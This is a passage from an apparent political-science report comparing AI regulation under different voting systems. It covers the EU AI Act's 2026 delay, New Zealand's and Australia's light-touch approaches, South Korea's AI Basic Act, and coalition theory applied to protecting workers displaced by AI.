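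In a spring 2024 survey, taken as the EU was completing the Act, majorities in all 11 countries also favoured an independent authority to oversee generative AI (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*). Support ranged from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain, which has no AI regulator. The Act set up an AI Office within the Commission and required each member state to designate its own authorities.

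The Act's general direction therefore matched majority opinion in 2024, as Lundgren and Tallberg's German results also suggest. But few Europeans hold strong opinions on the subject. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a 2026 survey in which between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or undecided about AI's merits. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of German attitudes, cites early evidence that awareness of the Act is uneven.

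HTN, a health technology news service, reports that 79 per cent of Europeans think digital policy should be a high or very high priority for the EU. The question named digital policy and did not ask respondents to rank it against other issues, an approach that also raised the figures in some American polls on data centres. Economic concerns and insecurity dominated the European Parliament's *EU-wide survey* (2026), published two days after the Council approved the delay.

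### How the delay came about

In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, partly blamed regulation for Europe's weak position in technology. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause because the technical standards did not exist. Polish and Czech leaders were also open to a delay. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period.

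Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the delay as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The day before, France and Germany had jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Trump administration had also spent much of the year criticising European technology regulation.

Kristersson's complaint about standards was accurate. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives three reasons for delaying the Act's rules: the late standards, slow preparation by national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than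 the EU had expected. It mentions consultations with "stakeholders" but not public opinion.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once it decided that the standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed starting dates. They had hoped to agree in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but argued over how the Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws. Under the compromise, the Act largely no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules.

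The European Parliament passed the law in a final vote of 423 to 57 on 16 June, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The table combines the Parliament's timeline with the before-and-after list in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
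|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
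| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also weakened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. An AI feature that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency usually no longer counts as a safety component. But the AI Office gained powers to demand information, run its own evaluations and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

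Critics disagree about how much the changes matter, but their views are compatible, since the high-risk duties survive largely intact but nobody has to meet them yet. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported the provisional deal as a softening of duties for industry. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only bought time.

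### The delay set against opinion

The pollsters asked about regulation in general, and someone who wants AI carefully regulated could still accept waiting 16 months for workable standards. Europeans also want some of what supporters of the delay promised. In the survey HTN reported, 74 per cent thought support for EU companies developing European-owned AI tools should be a priority. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between public opinion and policy than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

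The rules for general-purpose models also became stricter in practice during the same summer. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August, the day the rules for hiring and credit software had been due to start, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Policy thus moved closer to public preferences on general-purpose models but stayed the same on hiring and credit software.

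The new bans show that the EU can act quickly when the public notices a harm. The Parliament and the Council added them to the Commission's proposal after the scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people, and they applied within about a year of that proposal. In a 2026 Eurobarometer survey, 92 per cent of respondents called protecting children online a priority, according to the European Commission (2026). Another Eurobarometer survey in autumn 2025 found that about seven in ten were highly worried about disinformation and fake AI content (Evangelical Focus' *7 in 10 Europeans ‘highly worried’ about disinformation and fake AI-created content*). The EU also shortened the extra time that the Commission had proposed for existing systems to start marking such content. By contrast, the EU postponed protection for job applicants, few of whom will ever learn that software rejected their application.

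Public opinion conflicts more clearly with a second part of the Digital Omnibus, which would change data protection law. Member governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the Parliament. The privacy group noyb (2026) objects that the change would create "massive loopholes" for AI companies. A survey reported on 2 December found that most Europeans do not trust large technology companies with their data (Euronews, *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data*, 2026).

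### What lobbyists wanted, and how often they met officials

The Commission consulted the public in 2020, before it drafted the Act, and received 1,215 responses. About 42 per cent wanted a new legal framework for AI, another 33 per cent thought existing laws might need changes, and only 3 per cent thought existing laws were sufficient. Respondents were not a random sample, but they included several hundred businesses, so companies were not uniformly opposed to regulation.

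Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith studied such consultation responses in a 2024 article on what non-state actors wanted from EU rules. They found that every type of organisation had concerns about AI and supported regulation in some form. Businesses worried less about the harms and preferred laxer rules than other organisations, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This fits the resistance of France and Germany in 2023, because both governments had AI companies to protect. It also means the public can expect the most organised opposition to AI rules where AI companies are strongest.

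Business had far better access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside interests in 2023. Industry took part in 84 of them, civil society groups in 12 and academic researchers in one. The group later worked with the German group LobbyControl to analyse the spending that lobbyists declare in the EU's transparency register. Digital companies and their associations declared about €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023.

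Olson's theory would predict this imbalance, but the figures do not measure how much influence the spending had. The spending covers every EU digital law, including those on competition and online content. Officials may also meet with companies because they need information that only companies have. In 2023 industry outnumbered civil society by seven to one in the Commission's meetings, and the EU still adopted binding rules for general-purpose models.

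One possible reason is that business was divided that year, and Gilens and Page's results suggest that such division improves a bill's chances. A European association of small digital firms supported duties on the largest developers, because otherwise the smaller companies building products on their models would carry most of the legal responsibility. By 2025 manufacturers, banks and model developers shared an interest in delaying the high-risk rules. Those rules fall heavily on European companies that put AI into machines, medical devices and hiring systems, while the rules aimed most directly at OpenAI and Google started on time. Pressure from American technology companies alone therefore does not explain which parts of the Act the EU postponed.

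The technical standards are a better example of Culpepper's quiet politics. Corporate Europe Observatory found that about 55 per cent of the 143 members of the committee writing the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. The committee's lateness became the main official reason for the delay. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence that the members were slow on purpose, and there is none. They were writing standards for a fast-changing technology, often as volunteers. Still, when a law depends on industry experts to finish a technical task, an industry that dislikes the law has little reason to hurry.

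### Public opinion, the single market or habit?

Proportional representation might help explain why the EU regulated AI more strictly than the United States, but it cannot by itself explain why the EU passed the Act and then delayed it, because the EU's voting rules did not change between 2024 and 2026. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, examined official documents from the United States, the EU and China up to early 2025. They found that all three had begun to favour innovation over precaution, although they had started from quite different concerns. The United States has majoritarian elections, the EU has mostly proportional ones and China has no competitive national elections, so competition among them for investment and technology is a likelier cause of the shift than anything in their political systems.

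The governments that asked for weaker or later rules do not divide by voting system either. In 2025, majoritarian France wanted a delay, as did proportional Sweden and Germany. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because nearly all EU members use proportional or mixed systems, which leaves few majoritarian governments to compare.

Voters moved the European Parliament to the right in June 2024, but probably not because of AI. That March, it had passed the Act by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. Of the members who took part in each vote, 85 per cent supported the Act and 65 per cent later supported the delay. Members who abstained may have wanted either a stricter law or a looser one. Only about half of eligible Europeans voted in the 2024 elections, in 27 separate national contests, and they chose mainly on issues such as prices, security and migration. A shift to the right on those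 issues brought in members more sympathetic to business on AI. Europeans have more parties to choose from than Americans do, but those who wanted strict AI rules still had to accept a party's position on everything else.

Voters also cannot easily remove those responsible. A person who dislikes the delay would have to hold to account a national minister who voted in the Council, a member of the Parliament from one of several political groups and an unelected commissioner. The Commission's near-monopoly on proposing laws is also a veto point. If most Europeans wanted a stricter Act, the Parliament and the Council could only ask the Commission to introduce the bill, much as British committees can only ask ministers.

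The EU had a reason to legislate that did not depend on public opinion. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the legal basis for both the Act and the delay is Article 114 of the EU treaty. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the single market works. Without a common law, member states might have adopted 27 sets of AI rules, and a company selling hiring software across the EU would have had to comply with each. A single market requires common rules but not strict ones, which explains why even governments that disliked strict rules wanted some EU law. All 27 endorsed the final text in February 2024. The need for common rules also explains why the omnibus moved the deadlines for everyone instead of letting individual countries opt out.

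Much of the Act's form comes from the EU's established way of regulating products. The high-risk chapter follows the method used for toys, lifts and medical devices, in which a law sets general requirements, standards bodies supply the technical detail and manufacturers show that they comply. EU officials had used this method for decades, which made a broad AI law much easier to draft than it would have been in Washington. The method also caused part of the delay, because it does not work well until the standards exist.

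Public opinion probably mattered most where the Parliament and the Council went beyond the Commission's original proposals. They added the chapter on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT suddenly became famous, and the bans on sexual images after a scandal. Both cases fit the salience explanation. On the less visible parts of the Act, governments and companies settled the dates among themselves.

The speed with which the delay passed also complicates the argument about coalition friction. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, while the amendment took eight, although it also had to pass the Commission, the Parliament and 27 governments. A short amendment is easier to agree on than a new law, but the consequences of failure also mattered. In 2023, failed talks would have left Europe without an AI law, which some governments could accept. In 2026, they would have brought strict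 rules into force without the standards needed to follow them, which hardly any government wanted. This weakened the position of members of the Parliament who opposed a long delay, and the many veto points did not protect the existing law.

Switzerland has proportional elections but is outside the EU and has no general AI law, while France has majoritarian elections and is bound by the Act. In these two cases, EU membership, not the voting rule, predicts whether a country has a general AI law.

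Proportional representation may still have helped inside the Parliament, where no party could pass a text alone and smaller groups could bargain for stronger rights protections. But unlike British MPs, its members do not keep a government in office, so they can rewrite the Commission's bills without risking an election. A chamber elected by majoritarian rules can have the same freedom, as when California's legislature passed SB 1047 against the wishes of a governor from its majority party.

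## New Zealand, Australia and South Korea: AI rules under three voting systems

New Zealand, Australia and South Korea are not bound by the European Union's AI Act, so their governments could choose their own rules. New Zealand has a proportional parliament, a public that is among the world's most nervous about AI, and no general AI law. South Korea fills most of its parliamentary seats by plurality voting. Its public is far more enthusiastic about AI, and it has had a general AI law since January 2026. Australia, which has a majoritarian lower house, proposed binding rules and then set them aside.

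### How worried people are

In spring 2026, Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed with the same statements. The table shows the percentage who agreed, as reported in Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

| Statement | New Zealand | Australia | South Korea | 32-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 65 | 67 | 40 | 50 |
| AI products make me excited | 40 | 36 | 74 | 51 |
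| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46 | 43 | 67 | 55 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my personal data | 39 | 37 | 36 | 47 |

New Zealanders' and Australians' answers differ by at most four points. South Koreans are much keener on AI products but trust the companies no more than New Zealanders and Australians do. People can also be enthusiastic about AI and still want rules. In the Ipsos survey, China had the most excited public, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation.

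*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a larger survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked about regulation directly. It found that 81 per cent of New Zealanders and 77 per cent of Australians thought regulation was necessary, while only 23 and 30 per cent respectively thought existing safeguards were adequate. It also found that 34 per cent of New Zealanders were willing to trust AI. The Australian figure was 36 per cent, and 78 per cent of Australians were concerned about negative outcomes (HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*).

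### New Zealand before and after 1996

Until 1996 New Zealand elected its single-chamber parliament by plurality voting. It now uses a compensatory mixed system, in which voters cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party. A party qualifies for a share of the list seats if it wins 5 per cent of the party vote or at least one district.

In 1993, in New Zealand's last first-past-the-post election, the centre-right National Party won 50 of the 99 seats with 35 per cent of the vote. The left-wing Alliance won 18 per cent of the vote and two seats. Three years later, in the first election under proportional representation, the largest party won 44 of 120 seats, and the effective number of parties in parliament rose from 2.2 to 3.8. Since then only one party, Labour from 2020 to 2023, has governed with a majority of its own.

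Broken promises helped bring about New Zealand's change of voting system. In 1990 the National Party promised to abolish a surtax on pensioners' other income, then won a large majority and made the surtax harsher. In 1993, 54 per cent of voters chose the new system in a referendum. British Labour, elected under a voting rule similar to New Zealand's old one, has not kept its manifesto promise on AI either, although few British voters had AI in mind when they voted.

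The reform allows a before-and-after comparison with Australia, which kept its own voting rules. Suppose the law matched majority opinion on 50 of 100 issues in New Zealand before 1996 and on 62 afterwards. If the Australian figure rose from 52 to 60 over the same years, 8 points of New Zealand's 12-point rise probably came from changes that affected both countries. The other 4 would be the estimated effect of the new voting rule.

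AI policy cannot be compared before and after New Zealand first used its new voting system in 1996, because no government had an AI policy before then. The reform has not settled the question for social spending either, since Ferland's results did not depend on New Zealand. For AI, the best available comparison is between the two countries as they are now.

### A light-touch strategy

National returned to office in 2023 in a coalition with the free-market ACT party and the populist New Zealand First. In June 2024 the cabinet agreed on a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach" to AI. Ministers would consider more regulation only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks, according to a government paper quoted by the NZ Herald.

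A year later the science minister, Shane Reti, asked the cabinet to approve a national AI strategy. *Going for Growth* (2025), the cabinet paper released by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), shows that ministers knew the public was concerned about AI. Reti told them that New Zealand had ranked second of 32 countries for concern about AI products in the 2024 Ipsos survey. The paper also included a comment from the privacy commissioner that four out of five New Zealanders did not think current regulation was adequate.

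Reti listed low public trust and a shortage of skilled staff among the obstacles to businesses taking up AI. Ministers could have treated low trust as a reason to regulate, but Reti proposed voluntary guidance for businesses and a commitment to keep New Zealand's rules "no more restrictive" than those of comparable countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. This commitment ties policy to what other governments do, regardless of what New Zealanders want. It still allows some strict rules, since Denmark and Ireland are OECD members and have to apply the EU's AI Act.

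In the paper, Reti gave an economic reason for announcing a strategy, writing that the government needed a public position on AI for the sake of overseas rankings and to attract foreign capital. The case for AI's benefits rested partly on a forecast by Accenture and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, that generative AI could add up to NZ$75 billion to the economy by 2038.

Officials tested a draft with selected universities, research institutes, industry groups and other representative bodies. The paper mentions no public consultation on the strategy. The AI Forum, an association of more than 230 organisations, was consulted and was broadly positive. But many of those consulted wanted the government to do more, including investing in national capabilities, and the cabinet did not follow their advice. The evidence therefore falls well short of showing that these groups captured the policy,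 which was mostly what ministers in the centre-right government already favoured.

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released on 8 July 2025, relies on existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws. It aims to help businesses adopt foreign AI models, since building them would cost too much. Businesses welcomed the strategy, while critics called it a "dangerous path forward" (RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025)). Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, placed New Zealand among the most relaxed countries on AI regulation in *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025).

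Proportional representation has not brought New Zealand's AI policy close to public opinion, contrary to expectation. The three coalition parties won about 53 per cent of the vote in 2023, so the government represented a majority of voters on the issues that decided that election. AI was not one of those issues, and the parties could form a coalition without agreeing on an AI policy that matched public opinion.

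### The 2026 election

AI became more prominent late in the run-up to the election of 7 November 2026. For a time the Greens were the only party with an AI policy for the election, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* By 26 October six parties had published AI commitments, which News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) compares. The table gives four of these parties' positions on who should oversee AI.

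| Party | Who should oversee AI | Seats won |
|---|---|---|
| National | Existing departments, without a separate AI office | 40 |
| Labour | An Office of AI in the prime minister's department, and an online safety regulator | 36 |
| Greens | An AI office that would grow into an independent commission | 17 |
| ACT | Someone in government who follows developments abroad | 13 |

Penny Simmonds, National's technology spokesperson, warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". In its plan, *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, Labour promised an active government role so that a few large technology companies would not make the decisions. The Greens also wanted audits of high-risk algorithms and a right to challenge decisions made with AI.

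All six parties said new data centres should bring their own electricity supply. Voters easily notice electricity prices and building sites. Only 35 per cent of New Zealand respondents told Ipsos that AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs, against an average of 49 per cent across the 32 countries surveyed. In the United States, too, candidates of both parties turned against data centres, while Congress did not act on testing of advanced models.

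The final count on 27 November left New Zealand's governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, a party that represents Māori interests, had 58, and the centrist Opportunity Party had seven (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026). The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, would need Opportunity's support to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

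National won 28.35 per cent of the party vote but 40 of the 71 districts, so it would have governed alone under plurality voting, though people might have voted differently under that system. Under the current rules, it has to bargain with three other parties, and its position on an AI office is open to negotiation.

The result was also less proportional than usual. A party keeps every district it wins, even if its share of the party vote entitles it to fewer seats, and parliament adds seats to make up the difference. National won six more districts than its party vote entitled it to and Te Pāti Māori won four more, so parliament grew from 120 seats to 130.

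| | Seats by party vote alone | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|
| National, ACT and New Zealand First | 59 | 65 |
| Labour, Greens and Te Pāti Māori | 54 | 58 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 7 |
| Needed for a majority | 61 | 66 |

If seats were allocated by party vote alone, Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and Opportunity would together have had 61 of 120, a bare majority. With the ten extra seats, they have 65 of 130, one short of a majority. The two parties that most clearly promised an AI office therefore lost their path to government because of a detail of the seat formula. A bill to create the office would also need at least one vote from the three parties of the outgoing coalition to pass.

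Oliver (2026) reports in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* that Luxon repeatedly promised not to work with Opportunity, then dropped the promise after the final result. So politicians in proportional systems also break promises, often about who they will govern with. Oliver expected no new government before the new year. Chapman (2026) writes in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* that the policies of ACT, New Zealand First and Opportunity directly contradict each other in several places.

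In early December 2026 Luxon was therefore a caretaker prime minister, and the 2025 strategy was still in place. Opportunity is the kind of middle party that the case for proportional representation relies on, because National cannot govern without it. It could demand stronger AI rules in return for its support, but each demand on AI leaves it with less influence over other issues.

### Australia: ten guardrails, proposed and set aside

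Australians elect their House of Representatives in single-member districts by preferential voting. Voters rank the candidates, and the least popular candidates drop out one by one, with their votes going to each voter's next choice, until someone has a majority. Australians elect the Senate by proportional representation within each state and territory. Bills must pass both chambers, and governments rarely have a Senate majority.

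In September 2024 Ed Husic, industry minister in Australia's centre-left Labor government, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models. These would have required developers and users to test systems, manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and let people challenge decisions. Husic also published almost the same list as a voluntary standard that companies could adopt immediately. In November a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI.

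Labor won the May 2025 election with 94 of 150 House seats, on 34.6 per cent of first preferences. Husic lost his cabinet place soon afterwards in a contest between party factions, and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had found gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 followed this approach by relying on existing laws and regulators, and announced an AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million in funding. The government later set up an AI office to coordinate its response, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

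Labor and the Greens, who wanted tougher rules, together held 39 of the Senate's 76 seats, enough to pass a stricter law there. But the law could not pass the House without the government's support. A proportional second chamber can block or amend a government's bills, which helps little when the public wants a bill that the government will not introduce.

Australia therefore also contradicts the majoritarian expectation. A single party controlled the House, had already drafted its proposal and faced a public that wanted regulation, yet it chose not to act. It risked little at the next election because the centre-right opposition was unlikely to campaign for stricter regulation of business.

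Organised interests explain more of the detail. Technology companies and business associations argued that new rules would hold back investment, while trade unions asked for binding rules. Technology companies also wanted a copyright exception that would let them train AI on protected work without permission. Musicians, authors and news publishers campaigned against the exception, and the government ruled it out in October 2025, five weeks before it set aside the guardrails. Creators are a small group with a lot at stake, whereas the people the guardrails would have protected had no organisation of their own.

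### New Zealand and Australia as a matched pair

New Zealand and Australia both have a British parliamentary tradition and import most of their AI, and their publics gave nearly the same answers in surveys by Ipsos and by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. But their institutions and governing parties differed.

| | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Lower or only chamber | Proportional | Majoritarian |
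| Second chamber | None | Proportional |
| Government in 2025 | Centre-right coalition | Centre-left, single party |
| Main approach to AI | Existing laws | Existing laws |
| Specialist bodies | None planned by National | AI Safety Institute and AI office |

New Zealand's AI rules are slightly looser than Australia's, but they should be stricter if proportional representation had a large effect. The difference matches the parties in power, because New Zealand's Labour Party proposed an office much like the Australian one. Its leader, Chris Hipkins, defended the similarity, saying that matching Australia would give businesses "more certainty and stability".

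Hipkins's argument also weakens the comparison. Governments that copy each other are not independent observations, and New Zealand, with about a fifth of Australia's population, has good reasons to follow. The two countries also differ in several other ways. Proportional rules might push New Zealand towards stricter regulation while a centre-right government pushes the other way, leaving no visible difference. A better test would compare the countries while parties of the same leaning governed both. Labour parties governed both from 2022 to 2023, but that overlap ended before most countries had begun to write AI laws.

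The pair still rules out something. A voting rule strong enough to outweigh party, industry and low salience would have shown up here.

### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Koreans elect a president by plurality for a single five-year term. Of the 300 members of the National Assembly, 254 win districts by plurality and 46 come from party lists. The list seats are meant to compensate smaller parties, but the two large parties have weakened this effect by setting up "satellite" parties that compete only for list seats.

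In South Korea's April 2024 election, the Democratic Party won 161 of the 254 districts, or 63 per cent, with about half of the district vote. President Yoon Suk Yeol belonged to the rival People Power Party, so different parties controlled the presidency and the Assembly. Legislators had been debating AI bills since 2020. On 26 December 2024 the Assembly merged 19 of them into the AI Basic Act and passed it by 260 votes to 1. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

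South Korea's AI Basic Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in the country. Its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as hiring, lending, health care and energy.

| Duty | Who has it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI | Companies offering such products | Fine of up to 30 million won |
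| Appoint a representative in South Korea | Large foreign companies | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Label AI-generated content | Companies offering generative AI | An order to comply, then a fine of up to 30 million won for disobeying it |
| Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight | Companies offering high-impact AI | The same |
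| Assess effects on people's basic rights | Companies offering high-impact AI | None, because the law only asks them to make an effort |

Thirty million won is about US$20,000. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, or 15,000 times as much. The South Korean government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so companies could not face one before late January 2027.

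The Korean law's threshold for advanced models is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. When the law took effect, the science ministry said no existing model met all its criteria. The law was partly modelled on the EU's AI Act but, unlike that act, bans no uses of AI.

The strongest part of the Korean law may be the ministry's power to investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. British regulators have no comparable general power over AI, as a parliamentary committee complained in November 2026. But a company that ignores a Korean order risks only the same small fine, so the power depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

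### Public demand or industrial strategy?

Much of the Act promotes AI. It supports research, training data, data centres and small companies. The ministry that enforces the rules is also responsible for developing the industry. Governments of both main parties have aimed to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. A general law helps with this even if its penalties are weak, because companies learn what to expect and investors see that the government is committed to the industry.

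Civil society groups had some influence. An early draft would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later. The National Human Rights Commission and campaign groups objected, and the final law dropped this approach. They did not obtain bans on the most dangerous uses, and Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, complained that the law does more to protect the hospitals and banks that use AI than the people affected by their decisions. Companies were not satisfied either. In a survey by Startup Alliance, which represents start-ups, only about 2 per cent of AI start-ups had prepared a plan to comply.

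Public worry about AI is a poor explanation for South Korea's Act. South Koreans were much less nervous about AI than New Zealanders or Australians, whose governments passed nothing similar. The timing also suggests that few people were following the bill. The Assembly had impeached President Yoon twelve days earlier for declaring martial law, and it impeached the acting president the day after the AI vote. South Koreans may well support the law's aims, but there is little sign that public demand led to it.

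The voting rule explains the vote itself even less, because a bill that passes by 260 to 1 would pass however the seats were allocated. South Korea's case shows that a country does not need proportional representation or EU membership to adopt a general AI law. It only weakly supports the majoritarian expectation, because the law took more than four years and a single-party government did not push it through.

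Public anger did lead to a quick law on a different AI problem. In August 2024 South Koreans learned that Telegram users were sharing fake sexual images of students, teachers and others, often made with AI. Within weeks the Assembly made it a crime to possess or view such images, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. A company that disobeys an order under the AI Basic Act faces the same maximum fine.

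## Job loss from AI: whether coalition democracies protect workers more

Most of the AI rules that governments have argued over would bind companies that build or sell AI. Protecting people who lose their jobs to AI is different because the people who need protection are easier to identify. A call-centre worker whose employer switches to software knows what has happened, and so do the worker's colleagues. They may already belong to a union, which avoids Olson's free-rider problem because members pay dues for other reasons. The remedy is also mostly public spending on benefits and retraining, which governments have provided for decades.

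Some of the people who lose out to automation are harder to identify. German firms that installed robots tended to keep their existing staff but hire fewer young people, according to a study described in Gallego and Kurer's (2022) review of research on technology and voting, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. A school-leaver who never gets a factory job has no union and may not know that a robot is the reason. Unions do not always help such people. In heavily unionised American industries, pay in routine jobs held up but the number of those jobs fell faster.

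### Why the middle class might side with the poor

*Electoral Institutions and the Politics of Coalitions* (Iversen and Soskice, 2006) makes the best-known argument that voting rules affect this kind of spending. In its model, voters form three equal groups with low, middle and high incomes. Suppose the government can take at most £12,000 from each high-income household, £3,000 from each middle-income household and nothing from the poor. The government cannot leave a richer group with a larger net gain than a poorer one.

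Under proportional representation, each income group has its own party, and any two parties can govern together. If the middle-income party joins the low-income party, they collect £15,000 for each trio of households and split it evenly between their two groups. Each middle-income household pays £3,000 and receives £7,500, so it gains £4,500. If the middle-income party joins the high-income party, low-income households must still gain as much as middle-income ones. Each middle-income household gains only £3,000, so its party prefers to join the low-income party.

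Under majoritarian rules, a centre-left and a centre-right party both promise the middle group's preferred policy, which is to tax the rich in full and give £6,000 each to the middle and the poor. But voters can't hold either party to its promise. If a centre-left leader gives in to the party's poorer supporters, middle-income households pay £3,000 and get nothing back. If a centre-right leader gives in to the rich, taxes and benefits disappear and the middle group neither gains nor loses. The table shows what a middle-income household can expect if each leader has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the promise.

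| Voting rule | Siding with the left | Siding with the right |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £4,500 | £3,000 |
| Majoritarian | 0.8 × £6,000 − 0.2 × £3,000 = £4,200 | 0.8 × £6,000 = £4,800 |

The middle group therefore sides with the left under proportional representation and with the right under the other rule, although its interests have not changed. The poor gain £7,500 from the proportional coalition and can expect £4,800 from the centre-right party.

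The centre-left can still win a majoritarian election if its leader looks more trustworthy. Iversen and Soskice calculate the centre-right's chance of winning as

½ × (1 + 1 ÷ (1 + τ))

where τ compares what the middle group gains from a kept promise with what it loses if the centre-left breaks one. Here τ is £6,000 ÷ £3,000, or 2, so the centre-right wins two elections in three.

The historical record seemed to fit the theory. In 17 democracies between 1945 and 1998, Iversen and Soskice counted 342 years of centre-left government and 120 of centre-right government under proportional rules, compared with 86 and 256 under majoritarian rules. Germany was the exception, with 16 centre-left years and 34 centre-right ones. They attributed this to the Christian Democrats, a centre-right party that has many lower-income voters and must bargain with them internally. They also found that countries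 with right-leaning governments redistributed less, as did countries with many veto points.

### Disputes over the historical record

Iversen and Soskice left out governments they considered centrist, including those led by the Democrats in the United States and the Liberals in Canada. That removed 60 years of government that could have counted against the theory. In *Electoral Rules and Partisan Control of Government*, Höhmann and Tober restored these governments and took party positions from election manifestos instead of expert ratings. With these changes, only 49.5 per cent of majoritarian governments were to the right of the middle of their parliaments. Governments under proportional rules were still more often on the left, but the gap between the systems shrank from 29 percentage points to about 11.

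They also followed countries over time and found that governments did not become more left-leaning when the voting system became more proportional. This test is fairly weak because their measure of the voting rule, the number of seats per district, changed in only six of the 17 countries.

A larger study of 675 cabinets, *Is Proportional Representation More Favourable to the Left?* (Döring and Manow, 2015), supports part of the original claim. It found that majoritarian countries leaned right at every stage. Their citizens voted further to the right, and their parliaments were further right than their votes. One reason is that left-wing parties win cities by large majorities and lose many other districts narrowly.

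The two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. Höhmann and Tober compared each government with its own parliament, while Döring and Manow placed all governments on a common left-right scale. When Höhmann and Tober also used a common scale, about 66 per cent of majoritarian governments were on the right. Majoritarian countries have had more right-leaning governments, but their parliaments have leaned right too.

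Whether this counts as poor representation depends on why people vote as they do. If middle-income voters in majoritarian countries want lower taxes, a government that spends little on displaced workers is doing what they want. If they want more protection but don't trust the centre-left to tax them fairly, their votes understate how much protection they want. Election results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

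AI could also invalidate the model's assumptions. The model's middle group wants money from the rich and fears having to pay for the poor, but doesn't expect to need help after losing a job. If AI replaces accountants and software developers, middle-income voters will want insurance for themselves, and parties under either voting rule would gain by offering it.

### How workers reacted to earlier automation

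Robots and office computers mostly replaced people doing routine work in the middle of the pay scale. Gallego and Kurer report consistent evidence that these workers turned away from established parties, mainly towards the populist right. This shift was especially likely among workers who feared for their jobs but still had them. Those who had become unemployed were more likely to stop voting.

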